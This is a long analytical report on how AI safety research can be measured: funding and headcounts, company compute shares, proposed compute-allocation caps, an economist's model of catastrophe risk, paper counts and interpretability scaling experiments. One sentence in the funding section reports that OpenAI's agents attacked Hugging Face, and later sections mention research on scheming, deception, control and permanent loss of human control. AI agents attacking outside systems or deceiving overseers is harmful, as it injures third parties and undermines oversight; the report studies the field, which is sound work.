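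That $1 billion is for AI grants of every kind, including policy work and training for newcomers. Dividing it by the 1,100 people in McAleese's two lists gives about $900,000 per person, far more than most of them can cost. The lists probably miss many people, and much of the money probably pays for other things, such as computing power and new organisations.

Individual grants can be large compared with the groups that receive them. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. McAleese had listed Redwood at 10 full-time-equivalent staff. It is one of two groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Companies also support outside researchers, though on a smaller scale. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab offered researchers up to $50,000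 each in credits for its Tinker service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

Government bodies are easier to find in the headcounts than in the funding figures. McAleese lists 75 full-time-equivalent staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Critics of the field describe it as well funded. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has argued that public distrust of AI is manufactured, and he cited research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture. Fortune (2025) reported her finding that a small circle of donors had given more than $1 billion to efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI. In October 2026, Weiss-Blatt published a map showing a total of $2.879 billion.

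The new total mixes past grants, transfers and projected commitments, which don't add up to an amount spent. Suppose a donor gives $10 million to a fund, which passes it on to a research group. Counting both payments gives $20 million, although only $10 million is available for research. A promise of $10 million a year for five years adds $50 million to such a total on the day the donor makes it, and the donor may later give less. A funding map like this can show who has ties to whom, which is much of what Weiss-Blatt wants to establish. But dividing its total by a number of years doesn't give annual spending, and the total doesn't separate research from advocacy.

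The Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group, gives a still larger figure. It attributes $5.9 billion of past spending and $37.8 billion of pledges to a network of donors around Coefficient Giving. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes the New York Post's account of these numbers and calls it deceptive. The Bull Moose Project's own breakdown supports that criticism, since it attributes a combined total of just over $611 million, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion, to donations to candidates, "dark money" groups and AI safety organisations. Coefficient Giving also funds causes unrelated to AI, such as global health.

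Some safety money goes to politics instead of research, as Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* before the November 2026 midterm elections. Spending on campaign advertisements may change the law, and so affect how fast AI develops, but it doesn't explain how models work.

People who think the field has too few resources compare it with other large efforts. One commenter on McAleese's post called the field's headcount puny compared with the number of people working on climate change. Another replied that about 3,000 researchers had sequenced the human genome, and that a few thousand focused people can solve a major technical problem, although the comparison figures came from ChatGPT. A third thought that spending too little was a much worse risk than spending too much.

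Coefficient Giving's staff say they have money but not enough people to place it well. They had to close one open call for applications to spend more time recruiting founders for projects that nobody had proposed. A field can be short of researchers and organisations even when its donors have more money than they can give away, so large donations don't show that enough research is happening.

Funding for safety research also depends on the AI industry. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds, Stan reports. His projection assumed that Anthropic and OpenAI would both sell shares to the public, which Anthropic has since done. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, compiled for an October strategy meeting, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading companies were to lose about 80% of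 their value or revenue within two years. One participant reported an estimate of 10% from Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that several major donors, including Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, have much of their wealth tied to AI.

A crash would therefore cut safety funding at about the time AI progress slowed. One of Chen's commenters suggested this might be fine, since money would be less urgently needed. Even without a crash, funding totals are hard to interpret, because donations to safety tend to rise when AI companies become more valuable, whether or not researchers have found better uses for the money.

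### What companies spend, and where the ratios come from

Donation figures exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety research, most of which outsiders can't see. Anthropic has begun to publish some of this information. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research driven by AI systems took about 12%.

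*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic's filing for its share sale that allow a rough conversion into dollars. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. In the first half of the year, at least 73% of its computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers. If all of that 73% were research, 6% of it would come to about $240 million a quarter, or nearly $1 billion a year. The yearly amount is about as much as Coefficient Giving expects to direct from Good Ventures, and the quarterly amount is nearly 5,000 times the largest Tinker grant.

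The estimate could be far off. The 73% includes free users and the company's own use of its models, and the 6% is based on best-effort labels for a single week. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic also cautions that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model, so the share doesn't measure the whole effort. Even if the true figure were half of $1 billion, it would be a large sum that no map of donors includes.

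People often say that capability gets 100 or 10,000 times as much as safety, without saying what they have counted. If they are counting people, 100 to 1 would require 60,000 capability researchers for McAleese's 600 technical safety researchers, and 10,000 to 1 would require six million. If they are counting money, 10,000 to 1 would require $10 trillion a year of capability spending for $1 billion of safety grants, or $360 billion for a single $36 million grant. The larger ratio is therefore only plausible if it compares the whole industry's spending on data centres with one small category of safety funding.

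Data centres make the biggest difference to the smaller ratio too. Suppose 20,000 people work on capability and 600 on technical safety, and each costs $400,000 a year. The 20,000 and the $400,000 are invented for the example. The table adds Anthropic's research computing, at its rate in the second quarter of 2026 and under the assumptions above, first to capability alone and then to both capability and safety.

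| What the ratio counts | Capability | Safety | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | $8.0 billion | $0.24 billion | 33 to 1 |
| Staff, plus all research computing as capability | $24.2 billion | $0.24 billion | 101 to 1 |
| Staff, plus research computing split 94% to 6% | $23.3 billion | $1.21 billion | 19 to 1 |

The ratio triples when data-centre costs are counted only on the capability side, then falls by four-fifths when safety gets its own share of them. Comparing a company's whole computing bill with the salaries of outside researchers counts computing on one side only, as the second ratio does. If other companies used computing power in the same proportions as Anthropic, adding their bills would raise the second ratio without limit and bring the third closer to 16 to 1 (94 divided by 6). No other company's safety share is known, and theirs may well be lower.

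Even 16 to 1 is a wide margin, but a ratio at one date doesn't show whether safety is keeping pace. Anthropic's computing bill quadrupled in the year to the second quarter of 2026. If safety had a constant 6% of research computing and research kept a constant share of the bill, spending on computing for safety quadrupled too, while the number of safety researchers probably grew by no more than about a quarter. Two measures of the field's inputs can therefore diverge by a factor of more than three in a single year.

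### Promised and proposed shares

OpenAI made the best-known promise about computing power in 2023, when it pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, over four years. Aligning superintelligence means getting AI that is far more capable than people to do what people intend. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, less than a year after the pledge.

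The wording would have limited the pledge anyway, because it covered 20% of a fixed amount of computing power while the company kept buying more. If a company's computing power doubles every year, 20% of the original amount is only 2.5% of the total after three years. A promise of 20% of the company's computing power each year would have grown with that total.

Some researchers want safety research to receive a much larger share of resources. Gan cites a 2024 paper in which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, has tentatively proposed rules for how companies divide their computing power. As Gan summarises it, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) proposes minimum shares for serving customers and for safety research that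 companies conduct openly, limits on which model a company may use for research, and a ceiling on monthly risk.

By November the group had a simpler plan, which was to cap capability research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) illustrates the plan with a hypothetical company before and after it shifts its computing power.

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
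| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Research that does not advance capability, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Classifiers that screen for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Most of the computing power taken from capability research goes to serving customers. Safety research's share nearly triples, but this is a gain of only 7 percentage points, because the main aim is to slow capability progress. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They don't expect a year to be enough, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

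Any such rule needs reliable figures. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) wants companies to report regularly how they use their computing power and outside auditors to check the reports. Companies would log each job with the number of chip-hours it used, who ran it and on which model. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published on the proposal's own website, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. An error of that size is tolerable for checking that capability research has fallen from 64% to 19%. It is more of a problem for checking a safety share of 4%, because if the 6% refers to a company's total computing power, the error could exceed the share itself.

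### Gan's model of who should pay for safety

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks where extra computing power for safety should come from. A company can take it from customers, who then get less service, or from capability research, which then slows down. Gan's model covers the period from when AI can automate coding to when it outperforms top human experts in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, with 50% of computing power going to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Total computing power doubles every six months.

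The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its chance per month, given that it hasn't happened yet, is

danger = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, which builds up every month. The second term is the danger of moving to a more capable model. It depends on how much capability the company adds, so moving slowly doesn't reduce this term's total. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves all later danger. Slowing capability research gives S more time to grow before the most dangerous models arrive, but it also keeps each model along the way in use for more months.

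More computing power for safety makes S grow faster, with diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of all learning needs no dedicated computing power, since the company learns from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share. If s is that share in per cent, the speed of learning compared with the 5% case is

0.5 + 0.5 × √(s ÷ 5)

At 10%, learning is about 21% faster. At 14.8%, nearly three times the original share, it is only 36% faster.

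Gan then lets customers lose up to 11.5% of the service they would have received over the 18 months, and looks for the best way to allocate computing power to safety within that limit. A constant safety share of 14.8% reaches the limit and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. In the best plan Gan found that gives safety more computing power early, its share starts at more than a third and is back at 5% by the halfway point in capability, which cuts the chance of catastrophe to 51%. Starting high works better because early knowledge protects against everything that follows, and because customers lose less early on, when models are weaker and the company has less computing power to sell.

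None of these percentages is an estimate from data. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause at the start would cut 75% to 40%, a figure from the same example. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the same approach lowers the chance to 14%. In both cases the danger, summed month by month over the period, falls by just under half. So the model's assumptions about learning determine how much safety research helps, while the final percentage also depends on the starting figure.

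Other assumptions matter even more. In the main version, danger stops once AI outperforms top experts, perhaps because people can use an AI they still control to help align later ones. When Gan lets the danger continue past that point, a constant plan with the same budget leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

Gan's main question is whether computing power for extra safety work should come from customers or from capability research, and the answer doesn't depend on the 75%. Taking computing power from research delays better models for customers, and it also delays the day when research ends and its computing power can go to them. But the larger research's share is, the less it slows when it loses one percentage point. In the main version, taking from research becomes the better choice when research has more than 64% of computing power. Anthropic's accounts indicate that uses other than serving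 paying customers took up at least 62% in 2025 and 73% in the first half of 2026. Using the later figure, Gan concludes that the computing power should come from capability research. However, the 73% includes free users, so research's share could be below 64%, and the threshold also depends on assumptions about how much customers value extra service.

### What spending and staff numbers leave out

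Gan's model depends on how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan acknowledges in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), that nobody has measured this. Amodei argues that current models make safety research much more productive than it was a few years ago. If he is right, a dollar spent in 2026 buys more understanding than a dollar spent in 2023, but spending totals cannot confirm this.

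Researchers disagree about whether some past safety work helped at all. Commenting on *Dan Braun's Shortform* (Braun, 2026), a user named Buck thought that interpretability research that tries to reverse-engineer a model's internal mechanisms had probably been bad for the safety field overall, because the people doing it could have worked on something more useful. Braun had opened the discussion by thanking researchers whose ambitious projects had not worked out. Budgets don't show whether a project failed or produced a breakthrough, and even a failed project may have been a sensible bet.

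Duplicated work has a similar effect. McAleese's technical list has ten organisations under interpretability. If two of them independently find the same internal mechanism in the same model, the field has used two teams' resources to make one discovery. The second result still has some value as a check on the first, but if companies keep their findings private, outsiders can't tell useful replication from waste.

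Some safety research also makes models more capable. A team that finds out why an agent loses track of a long task may make the agent both easier to supervise and better at the task. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define capabilities work in a way regulators could use, but they consider the boundary too unclear to classify every project by its real effect. They would count doubtful cases as capabilities work, because wrongly restricting a harmless project does less damage than exempting one that speeds up AI. Under that rule, the share of a company's resources officially counted as safety research could fall even if its researchers kept doing the same work.

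The overlap between safety and capability research makes planning harder, as well as counting. Gan tested plans that a regulator must fix before learning how safety research works. When safety research had no effect on capability, not knowing its productivity raised the chance of catastrophe by no more than 0.15 percentage points at the main budget, compared with the best plan of the same kind. When safety research also advanced capability, the increase was as much as 5.9 points.

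## Publication counts and what they show

A count of papers seems closer to a measure of results than funding or staff numbers, because papers are an output of research rather than an input. Papers are also public, so anyone can repeat the count. But two large counts of AI safety papers seem to differ by a factor of four.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University tracks research trends in a database of hundreds of millions of academic articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 articles related to AI safety from 2018 to 2023. Yearly output grew 312% in that time, but safety made up only about 2% of AI research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, posted on LessWrong in 2026, covers the 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, have accepted since 2019. The share of these papers about safety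 rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

### How 2% and 8.3% fit together

Most of the gap exists because ETO's 2% is an average over six years, while 8.3% is the share in the latest year alone. The table gives the conference figures for each year, with the share of all papers since 2019 in the last column.

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share that year | Share since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
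| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 1.9% |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | 4.2% |

ETO's count stops at the end of 2023. By then, safety's share of all the conference papers was 0.9%, less than half of ETO's figure. So the conference count, which had seemed to show more safety research than ETO's, shows less over the years that both cover.

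The results differ because the two counts define safety differently. ETO counts research on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects, which includes work on alignment with human values, explainability, unwanted bias, user training and robustness to poor data. The conference study used a language model to classify each paper from its title and abstract, and counted only papers on misalignment and the safety of the most advanced models as safety. A paper on whether a self-driving car's cameras work in fog would probably count as safety research for ETO, but the conference study would classify it under reliability.

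The choice of publications probably has the opposite effect. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched papers from leading AI conferences for keywords, using a broad definition of safety that includes factual accuracy and hate speech. They put safety at about 9% of papers in 2022, far above ETO's 2%. The definitions differ, but a gap that large suggests that safety research is more common at leading conferences than in AI research as a whole, much of which applies AI to other fields.

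ETO's summaries give safety research's share of AI research for a whole period rather than for each year, but its growth figures show that the yearly share rose. According to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, AI research as a whole more than doubled between 2017 and 2022, while safety research grew 315%, to about four times its earlier level. Safety's yearly share may therefore have nearly doubled. The previous edition of the count, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, also gave a pooled share of 2%, so rounding and averaging hid the rise.

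ETO has since published data for 2019–2024. Its *AI safety* page lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles overall. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about two million AI articles. These estimates put safety's share at just under 3%. The same announcement reports more than 130,000 articles on large language models, up 886%. Over the same period, safety articles with American authors grew 66% and those with Chinese authors 365%. The growth rate for language models starts from a very low base, though, because they hardly existed as a subject in 2019.

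Comparing ETO's editions directly can be misleading. The 2018–2023 edition implies about 13,500 safety articles with American authors. The newer edition has only 11,829, even though it reports that American output was growing. ETO improved its records of authors' affiliations between the two editions, which probably accounts for much of the drop.

Some of the growth ETO measured may also come from its method. To train its classifier, ETO wrote simple rules for spotting safety articles and kept those that were right at least 74% of the time. Most of its examples are keywords, but it also mentions publication year. A rule that made newer articles more likely to count as safety would inflate the growth. ETO doesn't say how much weight a publication-year rule had, and it describes all its safety figures as estimates.

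### A narrow definition grows faster

A third count supports the conference result. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language technology and AI ethics. The share of papers on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, close to the 6.1% for 2025 in the table above.

The two counts aren't fully independent. They cover three of the same conferences and rely on similar definitions of safety and closely related DeepSeek models to read the abstracts. Silva did check the labels with Gemma, a model from another developer. The two models agreed on 98% of decisions about which papers to keep for a closer look, but on only 85% of decisions about whether safety or ethics was central enough to a paper for it to stay in the count. A human reviewer sided with the original model in 29 of the 34 disagreements over the second decision.

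The definitions, which Silva calls a design choice, have a large effect on the trend. Silva also counted ethics papers, which cover harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Safety and ethics papers together made up 5.1% of papers in 2020 and 12.4% in 2025.

| Count | What it includes | Earlier share | Later share | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silva, safety only | Aligning, interpreting and securing highly capable systems | 0.5% (2020) | 6.4% (2025) | 13-fold |
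| Silva, safety and ethics | The above, plus harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy | 5.1% (2020) | 12.4% (2025) | 2.4-fold |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Misalignment and the safety of the most advanced models | 1.0% (2022) | 6.1% (2025) | 6.3-fold |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Broad, including factual accuracy, hate speech and harmful content | 9% (2022) | 12% (2025) | 1.3-fold |

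Every count rises, and *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), which grouped papers by topic, also found safety and robustness among the fastest-growing subjects. But safety research's share grows 13-fold under a narrow definition and by about a third under a broad one, so people can choose a definition to argue either that the field is booming or that it has barely kept its place.

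The narrow definitions exaggerate the change in one respect, because they count research on highly capable systems and few of those existed in 2020. Suppose a researcher explained how an image classifier recognised dogs in 2020, then used a similar method on a large language model in 2025. Under Silva's rules, the first paper would count as explainable AI and the second as safety. The safety count would rise from zero to one, even though the researcher was trying to explain an AI system both times.

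### Safety and ethics as separate fields

Bias research is the largest source of disagreement over what to include, partly because the people who do it often work apart from those who study misaligned or dangerous models. Roytburg and Miller measured this separation in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They used keywords and then a language model to find 6,442 papers on safety or ethics among 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 6,442, 44.6% matched only safety keywords, 45.9% matched only ethics keywords, and the remaining 9.5% were mixed.

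Roytburg and Miller then mapped which researchers had written papers together. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were within either the safety community or the ethics community. The connections between the two communities also depend heavily on a small group, since the 1% of authors with the most co-authors were on 58% of the shortest paths between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher.

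The split is real but less complete than the 83.1% suggests. Among authors with at least two papers in the set, 51% had a mixed record. Co-authorship also misses researchers who read and use work from the other side without writing papers with anyone there. The labels depend on the words Roytburg and Miller chose for their two keyword lists.

Including ethics papers can more than double the count. Pure safety papers were 2.8% of the original 102,329, and adding the ethics and mixed papers raises the share to 6.3%. ETO's definition includes bias, unlike the conference study's.

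Neither choice neatly matches the work that adds to understanding of AI. An audit showing that a hiring model rejects qualified women adds to understanding, but it falls under ethics in the narrow counts. A new training method that makes a model refuse dangerous requests more often counts as safety, even if nobody learns why it works. Silva gives the example of toxic language filters, a subject split between safety and ethics. Several papers found that these filters harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. The filters are safety measures, and the papers show how they go wrong, but the papers were published and counted as ethics.

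Silva objects more broadly that the usual definition treats catastrophes as safety problems and harm to Black people as mere bias. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities in its abstract. Under that definition, most bias research counts as ethics, so Silva also checked the wording of abstracts in every class. Only 3 of 254 papers focused on race described the harm in safety terms.

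### What the papers are about and who writes them

The conference study also sorts its 2,328 safety papers by subject. Interpretability is the largest, with 657 papers. Alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as people intend, has 457. Another 298 cover adversarial robustness, or resistance to deliberately misleading inputs, and 286 cover red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Safeguards account for 199 and scalable oversight for 164.

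Some of the subjects most closely tied to severe risks have very few papers. There are 55 on tests for dangerous capabilities, 53 on monitoring, and 34 on scheming and deception. Nine are on control, which means preventing damage even if a model is working against its supervisors. Five are on "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the problem.

Based on the subject counts, a rough estimate is that 42% of safety papers (968) are about understanding AI. These papers cover interpretability, scalable oversight, dangerous-capability tests, monitoring, scheming and model organisms. Including red-teaming, which also reveals how a model behaves, raises the share to 54%. The rest are mostly about changing models or protecting them from attack, though such work can also produce understanding.

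These subject counts are less stable than the overall trend. Silva found 11 papers on dangerous-capability tests and two on control, despite covering more conferences. The conference study includes 2026, which explains some of the difference. Many papers could also fit under several headings, and each classifier had to choose one.

Silva also found that about 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, 38% examined a model's internals, and only about 1% studied people. That is very little for a field that needs to know whether people can supervise AI, since a benchmark score doesn't measure whether an engineer notices a mistake in an agent's code.

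Most of the growth has come from outside the organisations that specialise in safety. For papers with available full text, the conference study searched the affiliations and acknowledgements for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found a match in five of the nine safety papers from 2019 and in 150 of the 954 (16%) from 2026. Nine papers are too few for a reliable starting share. The researchers estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%.

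This helps explain how the number of safety papers could increase tenfold between 2023 and 2026 while the number of technical safety staff grew by roughly a fifth a year. Many of the new papers probably come from academics and company researchers whom the headcounts leave out. Some of these researchers may be new to the subject, while others may be continuing earlier work on models that now count as advanced. The study's data can't separate the two groups.

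Specialist organisations and large companies still influence many of the papers. MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, led 48 papers, more than any other organisation. Google DeepMind led 42, but its staff appeared on 107. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was credited in 120, twelve times as many as the next philanthropic funder.

The conference study also leaves out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears. Its 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. This affects the number of safety papers much more than their share of all papers, because that share is similar at the three conferences. If NeurIPS accepts as many papers as in 2025 and 8.3% of them are about safety, it will add about 440, bringing the 2026 total to roughly 1,440, nearly twice the 2025 total.

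### What companies publish and what they keep private

Much of the research on the most capable models happens inside companies, which decide what to publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) counted their public output in January 2026. The data included 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. A Gemini model classified each as about safety or not from the title alone. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic.

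The result for Anthropic surprised Finke because the company has a reputation for putting safety first. But a reader of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which the count missed. Finke also suggested that Anthropic's product teams may be publishing more. The levels are also hard to compare between companies, because a blog post on a company's front page isn't equivalent to an entry in DeepMind's index of papers.

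Another reader raised the more basic problem that companies rarely publish research that would help competitors build better models, but are more willing to publish safety work. Suppose a company completes 100 projects, 10 on safety and 90 on capability. If it publishes eight of the safety projects and 12 of the capability projects, safety makes up 40% of its publications but only 10% of its research. If it does the same mix of research the next year and again publishes eight safety projects, but only four capability projects, safety's share of publications rises to 67%. Finke had expected successful capability research to be published after about six months, but the reader thought most of it never would be.

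At least one company has become more secretive about its research. Google DeepMind introduced tougher internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some generative-AI papers, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026). The Financial Times first reported the change in April 2025, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

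Companies can also withhold research that would improve understanding of AI. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind reportedly held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. Such evaluations would help outsiders understand the models, and leaving them out makes safety's share of publications look too low. Missing capability papers make that share look too high. This second effect is probably larger, because companies do much more capability research, but outsiders can't measure either one.

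Few published papers study how AI affects people in daily use. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. It classifies 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. When each institution is credited in proportion to its share of a paper's authors, this research makes up 16% of company papers and 12% of university papers.

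Company research concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. In the peer-reviewed version, Strauss and colleagues (2026) list the neglected subjects as healthcare, commerce and finance, misinformation, persuasive and addictive features, hallucinations and copyright. In the preprint's count, only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers covered such subjects. Counted by the same author-weighted method, the companies produced about nine papers on medical settings and eight on misinformation. No paper from either group covered addiction or emotional attachment to AI.

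Strauss and colleagues found these papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, which probably missed some. Their medical terms included "hospital" and "clinician", so the search could have missed a paper about diagnosing cancer. But Chalkidis and Søgaard found a similar gap with different keywords. Only ten of about 18,000 conference papers in 2025 dealt with AI's effects on thinking and mental health, and none dealt with people losing skills by relying on it. That loss matters for oversight because programmers who stop writing code may become worse at checking the code AI writes.

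Companies could fill part of this gap from their own records, which show how people use their systems and where the systems fail. Outside researchers mostly can't see this information. Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved researchers access to usage logs, with privacy protections. They also argue that companies have little reason to publicise findings that could hurt sales or support a lawsuit, so companies may be the least likely to publish, even though they have the best data.

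### When papers are cheap to write

For most of the history of science, a paper took weeks or months of work, so the number of papers was a fair measure of effort. AI weakens that link because it can now run many experiments, draw the charts and write the text. The three conferences in the conference study have kept accepting between 20% and 30% of submissions, so when submissions rise, accepted papers rise too. Silva's data show about 7,000 papers at ICLR and ICML in 2025, and the conference study has nearly 12,000 for 2026. None of these studies measured how much of that increase was due to AI.

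If AI sped up work on every kind of paper equally, the number of safety papers would rise but their share would stay the same. However, safety papers may be easier than average to produce in bulk. An AI agent can attack a language model with thousands of prompts and score the answers automatically, but it can't as easily study how nurses use a chatbot over a month. Nearly all safety papers use automated metrics, so their share could rise just because they are easier to produce. AI also makes it easy to add a sentence about safety to an abstract, and the classifiers behind the main counts use little besides abstracts.

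Quality is harder to measure than quantity. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started with about 350 known papers, collected those that cited at least three of them, and had Claude read the ones Claude was confident were about safety. The resulting database has close to 4,000 papers. Its compiler, a newcomer to the field, gives the informal opinion that most are not substantive, because academics gain more from publishing something new than from reducing the danger. Citation counts suggest a more favorable view. ETO found that safety articles received 28 citations on average, compared with 16 for AI articles in general, though a paper can be cited without being right or useful.

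Reading one paper from that database each day would take eleven years, and the two conferences of 2026 alone added nearly three a day. Paper counts show which subjects researchers choose, and the nine papers on control are a clear sign of a gap in the conference literature. The counts are a much weaker measure of how well anyone understands the models, because a paper that explained how a current model decides to deceive its users would count the same as one that tried a familiar attack on a model nobody uses any more.

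## Experiments on whether more capable models are harder to explain

Researchers can also measure understanding directly, by trying to explain models of different sizes and scoring the explanations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define the "interpretability gap" as the difference between what models do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that it could widen as models grow. Experiments since 2023 have tested parts of that warning. Most compare models by size, because a developer can change the number of parameters while changing little else. Larger models are usually more capable, but size is only a rough measure of capability.

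### Automatic explanations of neurons

In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*). They ran text through GPT-2 XL and recorded how strongly each neuron activated at each token. GPT-4 then read the excerpts that activated a neuron most and wrote a short explanation, such as "words about the weather".

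A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then received the explanation and some text, but not the neuron's real activations, and predicted how strongly the neuron would activate at each token. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, with 1 as a perfect match. A stricter test replaces the neuron's real activations in GPT-2 XL with the predicted ones and checks whether the model's output stays the same, but this takes too much computing power to run on every neuron.

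Most scores were poor. OpenAI's announcement of the same name says that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had an explanation scoring at least 0.8. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes on the work by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), reports an average score of 0.147 in one layer.

The researchers also varied the size of each model involved. Scores fell sharply when they explained larger models, according to Atkinson and Feucht. Scores rose slowly when they used a stronger model to write the explanations, but GPT-4 still did worse than people. OpenAI suspected that later layers are harder to explain. Larger models usually have more layers, so depth may account for some of the drop in their scores.

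Another possible cause is that single neurons are the wrong thing to explain, since most of them respond to a mixture of concepts. The team therefore searched for weighted combinations of neurons that would be easy to explain. In the layer where neurons had an average score of 0.147, these combinations averaged 0.718. A layer whose neurons score low can therefore still contain patterns that are much easier to explain. The search selected for high scores, however, so the result doesn't mean that the whole layer is explainable.

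### What people can learn about vision models

A low score in OpenAI's experiment could also reflect a weak simulator. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) avoided that problem by testing people. The study used nine image-recognition networks, with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and 84 units picked at random from each. A unit plays roughly the role of a neuron.

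Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very little. They then saw two new images and chose the one that activated the unit more. Guessing would give a score of 50%. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

Participants scored about 80% on every model when the examples were real photographs. They scored slightly lower on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, the oldest, but most differences between models were not statistically significant. Training the same design on 400 million images instead of one million made little difference. The networks' own accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%, but participants did not understand the units of the more accurate networks any better.

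The 80% also overstates people's understanding, because participants could recognise a unit's most extreme cases without understanding how it responded to other images. In the main test, the two new images were the ones that activated the unit most and least out of a large collection. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme images for two of the networks, scores fell sharply. With computer-generated examples in place of photographs, they fell almost to chance.

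Larger networks were therefore neither easier nor clearly harder to explain, though the largest had only 13 times as many parameters as the smallest. *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME* (2024) found mixed results for language models. LIME explains a single answer by changing the input and recording which words affect the output. In larger models, the words it picked out had more influence on the answer, so the explanations were more faithful to the model. But those words overlapped no more than in smaller models with the words people had marked as reasons.

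### How sparse autoencoders work

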